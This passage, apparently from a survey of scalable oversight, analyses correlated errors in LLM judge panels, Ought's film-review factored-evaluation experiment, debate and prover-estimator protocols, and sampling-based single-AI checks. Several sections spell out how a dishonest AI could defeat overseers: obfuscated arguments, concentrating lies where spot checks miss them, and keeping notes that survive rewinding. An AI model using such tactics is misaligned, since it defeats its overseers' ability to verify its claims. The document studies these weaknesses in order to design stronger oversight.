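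Some of these "errors" are reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences on which the annotators also disagreed. Ambiguity cannot explain all of the correlation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that better weights may not help because weighted voting is the best possible rule only if judges err independently given the correct answer, which is unlikely for models with similar training data and designs.

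Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same model several times on a test of comparing answers and found correlations from 0.66 to 0.97. One small model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because that model was right less than half the time, independent votes would not have helped it either. Better evidence of the problem is that predictions of the panels' accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed independence, but were off by less than one when they allowed for correlation.

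High confidence does not protect against shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models judge the items on which a classifier, built to score work against a list of criteria, had made its most confident mistakes. The models repeated 96.0% of the mistakes. If they had erred independently, they would have been expected to repeat 50.3%. Human raters had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the mistakes are debatable.

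Panels of models can still be worth using. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 model-and-prompt pairings was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it was more accurate than any of its members. Correlation between members averaged 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so using a different family helped more than using a different prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the most strongly correlated pair came from two different companies, Anthropic and Google. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points.

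The only figure for people in these studies is an estimate. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the annotators' answers and found them worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate is somewhat too favorable to people because their own majority defined the right answers. It also comes from ordinary sentence pairs, whereas an expert trying to mislead would choose quotations that fool most readers in the same way.

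Showing judges good evidence can remove many shared errors. When Zhou and Lin gave their three models a trusted passage with each claim, the models no longer unanimously accepted any of the altered numbers. Of 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three accepted fell from ten to none. However, the passages directly contradicted many of these claims, and nobody had chosen the passages to deceive. The passages also led the models to accept more self-contradictory claims, about 14% instead of 1%.

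If organisers have time to recheck only some steps, picking those on which judges disagree will miss any errors that all the judges make. Zhou and Lin tested this approach on the altered numbers by sending only split votes back to the models with the trusted passage. The panel still accepted 20.1% of the false claims, because all three models had accepted them the first time and they were never rechecked. Rechecking every claim that a majority had accepted reduced this to zero.

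## The movie-review experiment

The calculations for combining judgments assume that people who see one step can usually tell a sound step from an unsound one. The most direct test of that assumption is *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published in January 2020. People played every part in the experiments. Evans (2020) wrote in a LessWrong post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the experiments involved no machine learning.

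### Fifty-one claims about films

Each trial started with a randomly chosen film review by the American critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and that opinion became the correct answer for the trial. The same expert built the supporting tree, and a second expert added the rebuttals.

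Ought produced 51 trees about 51 reviews, each in versions of depth 0, 1 and 2. In 49 of the trees, every step had at least four judgments, and the analysis was meant to cover only these. Of their root claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps in total, or about three subclaims per tree plus the step at the top. Judges made 2,722 judgments, each with a written explanation: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

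At depth 1, a judge saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of opposing ones. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim, and their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, which is slightly worse than a coin toss, but the difference could easily be luck. Judges could tell so little from the claims alone that any better performance at depths 1 and 2 had to come from the arguments.

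### The best result at each depth

Ought looked separately at each depth for which percentile of the judges' credences, and which threshold, accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts, including rejections, that are right.

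| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The columns don't cover quite the same trees. The counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51, while those for depth 2 add up to 49. The two-tree gap matters because depth 2 produced only one more correct verdict than depth 1 (34 against 33).

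A precision of 0.91 sounds impressive, but it rests on 11 accepted claims, of which 10 were true. Let *p* be the share of accepted claims that would be true in the long run. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which 10 or more successes in 11 would occur only 2.5% of the time:

11*p*¹⁰(1 − *p*) + *p*¹¹ = 0.025

This gives *p* = 0.59. At the upper end, 10 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p*¹¹ = 0.025 and *p* = 0.998. The true precision could therefore be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%. Accepting trees at random would give a precision of 49%.

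Even this wide interval is too generous, because it is valid only if the researchers fixed the percentile and threshold before seeing the data, and they chose both afterwards. They also considered only settings with a precision above 80%, so the published precision could not have been lower, however badly the judges did. Such a search can find high precision in noise. In the depth-0 column, precision is perfect even though the judges had no evidence, because the chosen setting accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Two trees picked at random would both have true root claims about a quarter of the time.

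The search also produced a very different rule at each depth. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest credence anyone gave. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments and passed only if hardly any of them fell below 23%, so one sceptical judge could make the whole tree fail. Under such a rule, a tree with more judgments is more likely to fail whether its claim is true or false, and Ought did not hold the number of judgments per step constant.

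### How much depends on the settings

Ought published depth-2 results for three settings to show how much the results depended on the setting. The last two columns below give the only counts that fit the published rates.

| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 9 | 1 |
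| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 12 | 8 |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 6 | 4 |

The middle setting suits someone who wants to be cautious without giving every judge a veto. It accepted 20 trees, of which 12 had true root claims. Picking 20 of the 49 trees at random would do at least as well about one time in six, so at this setting the experiment offers little evidence that the method works. The researchers had chosen a threshold in advance, based on their earlier work, but they decided the new set-up was too different for it to be useful and did not report the results it would have given.

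The settings matter so much because judges of the same step disagreed widely. Some true claims received high credences from nearly everyone, but no false claim received low credences from nearly everyone. Ought had expected several judges per step to smooth out occasional mistakes. With disagreement this wide, the choice of percentile decides which group of judges' credences the method uses.

Two of the published results together show that the judgments sorted 20 of the 49 trees into true and false root claims with only two mistakes, and left the other 29 unsorted. At the first setting in the table, ten trees passed, and nine of them had true root claims. Ought also counted ten trees that had at least one step with a 25th-percentile credence below 25%, and nine of those had false root claims. No tree can belong to both groups, so 29 trees remain. By subtraction, 14 of them had true root claims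 and 15 had false ones.

An overseer could still use a method like that by accepting one group, rejecting another and having someone read the full text for the rest. But both cut-offs came from looking at these same trees, so new trees would probably not separate as cleanly.

### False claims that passed

Ought examined the mistakes more closely at the middle setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. In the text, Ought reports nine false positives and twelve false negatives, but the published precision of 0.60 and accuracy of 0.59 require eight false positives. With nine, both figures would be 0.57. Perhaps one tree fell exactly on the threshold and the researchers classified it differently in the text and in the published rates. Their list of causes includes nine trees, so the figures below use nine.

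Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine trees. Eight trees contained steps that were too complicated, and seven had both problems. The claim that the reviewer was glad the political statement of the film banned in China had spread shows how the two problems are related. All four of its subclaims could be true, and every judge who checked one against the quotations could be right, but the judges at the top still had to notice that nothing connected the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics. Dividing the claim had made the other steps easier but had not broken up this inference, which was the hardest.

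Ought proposed breaking complicated steps into smaller ones, which requires larger trees. In this case, an expert could add the subclaim that the reviewer was excited *because of* the film's politics. The judges of that subclaim would then ask for a quotation about the reason, and the review contained none. But the malicious expert does not want to add it, so someone else would have to insist on it, such as an opposing expert who could object in their own words.

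The claim about the high-school activists failed instead because the reviewer's words were ambiguous or figurative, which was a factor in three of the nine trees. Judges who took the words literally were therefore not reasoning badly. Ought suggested training people to deal with figurative language. That might help, but judges who learn to distrust such phrases will also distrust them when an honest expert quotes them to support a true claim.

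For three of the nine, the researchers decided on reflection that the root claim was not necessarily false. They also called the truth of five of the rejected true claims ambiguous. The answer key was therefore open to dispute in eight of the 21 mistakes. Dropping those eight trees and reporting a higher accuracy would be wrong, because Ought examined only the trees that produced mistakes, and the correct verdicts may include debatable claims as well.

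### True claims that failed

Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false negatives. Some trees didn't give clear enough evidence for the claim, some contained vague claims, and some had subclaims that were more specific than necessary. Because every step has to pass, an overly specific subclaim can cause a true claim to be rejected. Suppose an expert defending the claim that the writer of the ferry letter wanted to keep the ferry adds the subclaim that she blames Councillor Dunmore personally. The letter shows only that she dislikes his account of the change, so a careful judge rejects the subclaim. The true root claim then fails too, even though it didn't depend on whether she blames Dunmore.

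Better training and a second reader could remove many such mistakes. Indirect evidence, which played a part in six of the twelve, is harder to handle. Ought illustrates it with a paragraph from a review of a film about a woman called Ruth, who puts up with other people's rudeness until she snaps. The reviewer describes how Ruth has to deal with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a man in a pickup truck revs his engine and fills the road with black smoke, and a friendly stranger in a bar gives away the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence reveals much about its quality.

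Ought expected bigger trees to handle such cases. For instance, an expert could support the subclaim that the reviewer sympathizes with Ruth by quoting the phrase "essentially decent people like Ruth". They could support another, that the reviewer finds the bar scene affecting, with the remark that it will "break the hearts" of some readers. Both subclaims are easy to check, but someone still has to decide whether a critic who writes about a character this way is recommending the film, which depends on the tone of the whole paragraph. A deeper tree would make the paragraph's contribution explicit but wouldn't necessarily make that last inference safer.

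A stricter threshold would have stopped more false claims, but the method already rejected half of the true ones at the middle setting. Ought cared more about false positives, and the fitted depth-2 rule reflects this.

### Whether the claims were a fair sample

In an appendix, Ought listed weaknesses in the experiment and asked readers to interpret the results cautiously, since it did not believe they applied to a broad set of claims. Whoever wrote a root claim also wrote its tree, under instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. The writers were employees who knew the experiment's purpose and might have unintentionally favoured one result. The trees were also small, so the claims had to stay close to the text. Claims that need longer chains of inference might produce quite different results.

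These choices should have made the method look better than it would in ordinary use, where people also ask questions that don't suit a tree with three subclaims. Ought found its unimpressive results somewhat reassuring because they suggested that it had not happened to pick a narrow set of convenient claims. That is reasonable, but it also means that the method struggled even on claims written to suit it.

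Other weaknesses could have biased the results in either direction. The experts may have been worse at supporting false claims than true ones, or worse at rebutting some kinds of claim than others. If they supported false claims badly, judges would have rejected those claims because of poor writing, and an AI system that argued well would get more of them accepted. The experts who wrote the false claims also thought them more obviously false than the judges did, as expected, since only the experts had read the reviews.

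Judges sometimes knew more than the design allowed. There were too few participants to give every step in a tree to a different person, so many rated several steps of the same tree and might have used what they learned from one subclaim and its quotations when judging the next. The organisers avoided such assignments where they could, asked participants whether earlier work had influenced them, and discarded the judgments of those who said it had. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions depend partly on participants noticing what influenced them, and they may not always notice. Knowledge from other steps could make judges more accurate than they would be if each saw only one step.

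The researchers also changed the instructions slightly during the experiment in response to feedback, but doubted that this affected the results. They thought the judges' wide disagreement was a sign that the task was unclear, and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Two sensible people can differ about what a film critic implied, but disagreement about arithmetic would point to a problem with the procedure.

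Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the Alignment Newsletter in February 2020. He cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the low accuracy at depth 2, because it might be specific to film reviews and the method might do better on questions with clearer answers. He also suggested combining several judgments, but the experiment already combined an average of 7.5 per step. He may be right about clearer questions, but many claims that an overseer would want to check are about what a text means or implies, and film reviews are a fairer test of those than arithmetic is.

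### The missing benefit of depth

Factored evaluation needs accuracy to hold up, and preferably to rise, as trees get deeper, because deeper trees are how it would reach arguments too long for one judge. Ought hoped eventually to check claims about entire collections of books. Its data do not show that even the second layer helped. The best accuracy was 69% at depth 2 and 65% at depth 1. If the two sets of verdicts are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 14 percentage points in favour of depth 1 to 23 in favour of depth 2. (A comparison tree by tree would be more precise, since both versions argued for the same claims.)

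This result is more disappointing because depth 2 had advantages. Its top judges saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of opposing quotations, compared with 400 characters in total at depth 1. Some of the extra characters were uninformative standard wording, so the real difference was smaller. The judges of a depth-2 tree probably also saw more of the review between them, because each subclaim came with its own quotations. Depth-2 trees also used four and a half times as many judgments as depth-1 trees.

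A true advantage of four or five percentage points would still be useful if it grew with each layer, but 49 trees were too few to detect it. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,600 claims at each depth, again treating the samples as separate. Ought acknowledged that depths 1 and 2 might be too similar and called the comparison one of the most interesting pieces of follow-up work. The experiment therefore leaves open whether dividing an argument further helps, and the method's promise for long arguments depends on that.

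The experiment does provide some evidence for a more modest ability. People who were only guessing when shown a claim alone could often recognize a very bad argument for it from a few hundred characters, and they rarely agreed with each other that a false claim was true. The comparison between depth 0 and depth 1 suggests that short evidence from both sides helps. That comparison doesn't require a tree, since a depth-1 argument has a single step.

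### Why the experiments ended

Ought released all the trees, credences and written explanations so that others could build on them. No one appears to have replicated the experiment or reanalyzed the data. The writer Wei Dai commented under Evans's announcement that the results did not seem very conclusive and that the promised further experiments had not appeared. He asked what had happened and what it implied for the approach, but got no reply there.

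Ought later said it had finished the experiments at the end of 2019, before the report came out, and had since built Elicit, initially a tool to help people make forecasts. In October 2020, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* still listed factored evaluation among "yet unproven approaches" that might be needed to train systems beyond human ability. It also described human work as too expensive for Ought's aim of making good reasoning abundant.

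That remark was about the whole mission, not the film reviews, but the experiment illustrates the problem. Checking one claim about a single-page review at depth 2 took 32 judgments, plus the work of two experts. With the same number of judges per step, a tree of depth 5 with 121 steps would need about 900 judgments. A general shortage of money is a less likely explanation, since Ought announced $3.8 million in donations in its *Updates* after the experiment and before the move to forecasting.

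Ought gave its fullest explanation in August 2022, when it answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. The team had wondered whether to divide up reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and the team doubted that they would hold up in real use. It preferred to build a product, because users would determine which tasks mattered.

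This account fits the data. A poor result on film reviews could mean that reviews are too subtle, that the opposing experts needed to write in their own words, that the trees were too shallow, or that people cannot check arguments this way. The experiment varied only the depth of the trees, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

Ought kept the idea of dividing up reasoning in Elicit, which had become a research assistant by 2022. Ought gave the example of checking whether a medical study was double-blind. The system could break this into smaller questions: first whether the participants and the researchers knew who was receiving the treatment, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentioned one. A small model would answer the last question and identify the relevant words. This resembles the lower levels of a claim tree, with a model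 in place of each judge. But no malicious expert chose the paragraphs, and the questions had much clearer answers than those about a critic's attitude.

Ought also named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in continuing work on factored cognition. Its own later projects included a software library and tutorial for dividing tasks among language models, and it eventually spun off Elicit as a company. Ought lists no further experiment in which people judged the separate steps of an argument.

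## Long arguments and hidden flaws

The film-review trees had about four steps each. Many claims that an overseer would want to check depend on far longer arguments. Suppose a council receives 40,000 letters about the Skerrow ferry, and an AI system reports that most of the writers want it back. The argument for this claim has at least one step per letter. If every step needed several judges, checking it would take more work than having people read all the letters.

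Theorists have therefore looked for ways to check a few steps and still trust the whole argument. In some of their results, a judge can settle a dispute over a million-step argument by checking a single step. These results depend on strong assumptions about what the experts can find and how reliably the judge can check it.

### Checking one step in a million

In cross-examination, one expert writes out every step of an argument and the other points to a single step they say is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For the ferry letters, the first expert, Alice, lists every letter with a label ("wants the ferry" or "does not") and a running total. If her final total is wrong, some line must be the first with a wrong total. The total on the line before was still right, so Alice has either mislabelled this letter or added incorrectly. The second expert, Bob, points to this line, and the judge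 reads one letter and two totals.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. They model the argument as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes two bits (zeros or ones), applies a fixed rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1", and outputs one bit. The last gate gives the answer. The debate query complexity of a question is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must be able to read to be sure of the right verdict. If a circuit with *s* gates can answer the question, this number is at most

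log₂ *s* + 3

To prove this, suppose Alice claims that the answer is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate, either because its output does not follow from its two inputs or because it is the last gate and Alice has given it the value 1. Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, which are Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. Bob wins if his complaint is correct, and otherwise Alice wins.

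- If the true answer is 0, Alice can write down the correct value of every gate. Each value follows from its inputs and the last one is 0, so Bob has nothing to complain about.
- If the true answer is 1, Alice may admit it at the last gate, and Bob points there. Otherwise her last value is wrong. Going through the circuit from the input towards the answer, Bob stops at the first gate with a wrong value. Its inputs are right, so its value does not follow from them, and he points to it.

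The expert with the true answer can therefore always win. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, slightly over a million, the judge reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one bit, so a billion gates would take about 33.

With a judge whose computing time is limited, debate can settle roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an extremely long time. The paper's main theorem is that the problems debate can settle in this way are exactly those for which the judge needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out each step by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in those steps.

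No debate can work with far fewer queries. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2*ˡ* places where they might look. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of a text, *ℓ* must be more than log₂ *n*, or about 20 for a million bits. This is only a minimum, though the paper concludes that around 20 queries are enough for an input of this length however complex the problem is. For a problem whose circuit has *n*² gates, the earlier upper bound gives 43.

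Even 43 bits would be very little to read, but that count leaves out most of the work. The theorem assumes that both experts are all-powerful, so Alice can write out a computation of any length and Bob can find any error in it. It also assumes that the judge never errs. Checking a gate only requires looking up a rule, whereas deciding whether a sarcastic letter asks for the ferry back takes judgment. The researchers leave open how such human judgments, or experts with limited abilities, would change the count, and whether debates between real language models would need so few queries.

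One advantage of cross-examination is that a judge's mistakes don't accumulate as they do under the weakest-link rule, because the judge evaluates only one step. But Bob chooses that step. If one in 10,000 of Alice's million honest steps would mislead most judges, a malicious Bob has 100 to choose from.

Alice may also be unable to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a computation may be short in the form an AI uses but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. The experts then have to expand the argument one branch at a time and leave the rest unwritten, as in Ought's Most Interesting Branch. The honest expert can catch a lie this way only if they know which branch contains it.

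### Flaws that neither side can find

The honest expert often does not know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument without knowing the answer themselves.

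The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. Malicious debaters would, for example, say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning suited them. As a remedy, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater from the moment of the statement, which would not know how the debate had continued. (Barnes and Christiano called this "cross-examination" too. People cannot be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in.)

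They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both experts know that the conclusion is false but neither can tell which step is wrong. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick mathematical test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. A malicious expert claims that it is prime and offers two subclaims, that it has no factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. At least one subclaim must be false. An honest expert who could reliably tell which, here and each time the range is split again, could factor the number.

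Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for arguing for a false claim. Let *F* be the false claim, and let *A* be some statement about as likely to be true as false. The malicious expert argues for *A* and for "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and the expert need not know which. If *A* is false, the first is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one.

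The expert can then split each subclaim again. To support *A*, they pick another even-odds statement *B* and make two claims. The first is that *B* implies *A*. The second is that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. Both claims are true if *A* is true, and exactly one is false if *A* is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, and exactly one is false.

If one of *n* steps is wrong and nobody can tell which, a judge who checks one step at random finds the flaw with probability 1/*n*. Checking *k* different steps raises this to *k*/*n*, so ten checks of a 1,000-step argument have a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and a 95% chance requires 950 checks. Debate is unnecessary if that much effort is available because, as Barnes and Christiano note, the experts could write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step.

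A judge cannot solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Two honest arguments already had about 30 questions each when the researchers had expanded them less than halfway. The biggest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between about 100% and 96%, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. An honest opponent of an obfuscated argument has to say that one of the steps must be wrong without knowing which, and a malicious opponent can say the same against a true claim.

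The honest expert may have good reasons for suspicion but be unable to explain them. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems might feel that an approach will turn out badly, but a layperson cannot check that feeling. In the RSA example, an honest expert could at least explain that factors are hard to find, so a failure to produce one proves little. Barnes and Christiano saw no such telltale difference in the physics arguments.

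They thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary language, but not evidence of how often it would defeat debate. They gave no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

This trick fails on small claim trees, because organisers can send every step to a judge, and one of them will see the flawed step. For larger arguments, Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only those that would still be correct if a few steps were wrong, unless someone finds a class of arguments in which experts can reliably locate flaws.

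### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare him to a programmer reviewing a colleague's code. Reviewers often can't find a bug, but they can say which parts probably contain one and ask for tests. The debate works like this:

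1. Alice, the prover, says whether the claim is true. Bob, the estimator, states a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true in this round, and therefore whether the claim does.
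4. If Alice said "too low" about a probability *p*, she gains 1 − *p* when the claim comes out true and loses *p* when it comes out false. If she said "too high", the signs are reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with it from step 2. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

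Alice also receives a payment at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Payments then grow by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither expert knows which. If Bob had to name the false one, he would be right only a quarter of the time. Now he can say that each subclaim is 75% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. This agrees with his earlier statement that the whole claim has a probability of 0%, so Alice gains nothing from comparing the two. She then picks a subclaim and says that 75% is too low. If a human judged it immediately, she would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the rest of the time:

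0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns Alice nothing on average. To profit, she would have to know something about where the flaw is that Bob's probabilities do not reflect. If she hides the flaw again among four smaller subclaims, each has a 1 in 16 chance of being false. After ten rounds, that chance is about one in a million. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps her. Lying also tends to lose her the opening payment, since a good estimator's first probability usually favours the truth.

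Suppose a malicious Bob gives a true claim a probability of 20%, and Alice says that this is too low. If he then rates the subclaims honestly, the claim comes out true and Alice profits. If he underrates the subclaims too, she picks the one he underrates most and continues from there. Eventually, either Bob contradicts his earlier probabilities or a human judgment does. Because the payments rise, Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

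### The need for stable arguments

Bob can escape this trap if an argument is delicate. Suppose a true claim depends on all 100 of its subclaims. Bob can give each subclaim a 99% probability and say that exactly one is false, as with the lottery tickets. This implies that the claim is certainly false, although none of his probabilities for the subclaims is off by more than one percentage point. Alice therefore has very little to gain from any of the subclaims.

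The protocol therefore requires stability. A way of splitting a claim is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. If the claim needs all of *q* subclaims to be true, *ρ* is *q*, because the error probabilities can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random quarter of them were always wrong, each would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

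An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, dated July 2026, limits the change in each subclaim's overall probability, as above, instead of the change in its probability given the other subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, also describes prover-estimator debate as a solution only for problems with sufficiently stable splits.

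Only true claims need a stable supporting argument. Alice may lose when defending a true claim if she has no stable way of supporting it or cannot answer every subclaim herself, but a false claim should lose on average in either case. This suits an overseer who fears false positives more than false negatives, but the stability requirement excludes mathematical proofs and other arguments in which every step matters. It also weakens the claim of "avoiding" obfuscation in the paper's title. The abstract uses the more cautious word "mitigate".

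Other conditions limit how soon anyone could use the protocol:

- The work required of Bob grows steeply with the number of subclaims per split. The researchers' estimate contains a factor of 2³*q*, which is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten.
- The reward for honesty shrinks with depth. Developers would need on the order of *ρᵈ* debates of *d* rounds to get a useful training signal. For ten rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if *ρ* is 2 and a million if it is 4.
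- The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds him.
- The guarantee concerns average payoffs over many questions, so one important false claim could still succeed.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play both roles, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge. They started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards. The training failed, as the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn. In the published transcript, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's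 probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the cause is structural, meaning that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not produce it in practice. Their experiment cannot rule out that the models were too weak. The protocol depends on good splits, so a prover that can't split a claim sensibly doesn't test it. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's answers instead of through the game's payoffs. They acknowledge that their trees were shallow and that they never tested resistance to obfuscated arguments.

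### Doing without an opponent

Debate needs an honest expert about as capable as the malicious one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic because developers may not know whether any of their models is truthful. They propose proofs in which a single, untrusted AI has to convince the judge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) suggests that an opponent sometimes adds nothing. In the paper's setting, only the prover holds the evidence for the claim, and any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single-prover argument with the same guarantees.

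Chen and colleagues' main protocols require robustness instead of an honest opponent. The conclusion must stay the same even if a small share *ε* of the human judgments behind it change. The AI first commits to its answers to all the small questions. It then proves, without human judgment, that these answers lead to its conclusion. Finally, people check a random sample of the answers.

Suppose only 16,000 of the 40,000 letter writers want the ferry back. To report a majority, the AI has to mislabel more than 4,000 letters, or a tenth of them. A random check then finds a wrong label at least 10% of the time, so the probability that *k* checks all miss is at most 0.9*ᵏ*, which is below 5% after 29 checks. If the AI has to mislabel a fraction *ε* of the letters, about 3/*ε* checks are enough to bring this probability below 5%, however many letters there are. But if 49.9% of the writers want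 the ferry, the AI needs to mislabel only about 40 letters, and about 3,000 checks are needed.

The AI must not be able to choose its labels after learning which letters people will check, or it could label just those correctly. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the AI hand over mathematical fingerprints of its answers in advance. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) instead restore the model to a saved state before each question, so it cannot remember earlier questions and adapt its answers to them. Barnes and Christiano had earlier made a similar proposal to question saved copies. Rewinding fails if the model can store notes somewhere that rewinding does not erase.

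Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on computations that called an image classifier up to 67 million times. The checker needed to call it only about 76 times, with a permitted error of about one in a trillion. By the formula above, so few random checks are enough only if changing the result would require about 30% of the answers to be wrong. The classifier also took the place of human judgment, so the experiment did not test how well people would check the answers.

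No proof of this kind can work for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all, which is the same difficulty that makes obfuscated arguments possible. One of Chen and colleagues' own examples, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, seems to have this problem. A single bad clause among 500 would ruin the contract, and a sample of 29 clauses would miss it 94% of the time.

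They suggest making fragile tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered human errors but not against an AI that chooses where to lie. If 500 clauses each get five answers, the AI needs to falsify only three of the 2,500 answers, all about the same clause, which is an even smaller share than one in 500.

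Chen and colleagues also describe a protocol that makes only one query and does not require robustness. It applies when the source of the answers has a simple algebraic structure. People can build a database with this structure, but human judgment is not known to have it.

### When the judge sometimes errs

In these single-arguer proofs, human answers are correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a judge who makes mistakes. The judge questions one AI, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks pass.

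Let *p* be the chance that a correctly done check exposes a false claim, and let *c* be the chance that the judge does the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check the judge does incorrectly. It then passes one check with probability at most 1 − *cp*, and *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *cp*)*ⁿ*. If the AI always answers adequately, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least *cⁿ*. The result holds even if the AI adapts its answers to earlier questions. The judge can also pursue suspicious details, as long as enough checks remain random.

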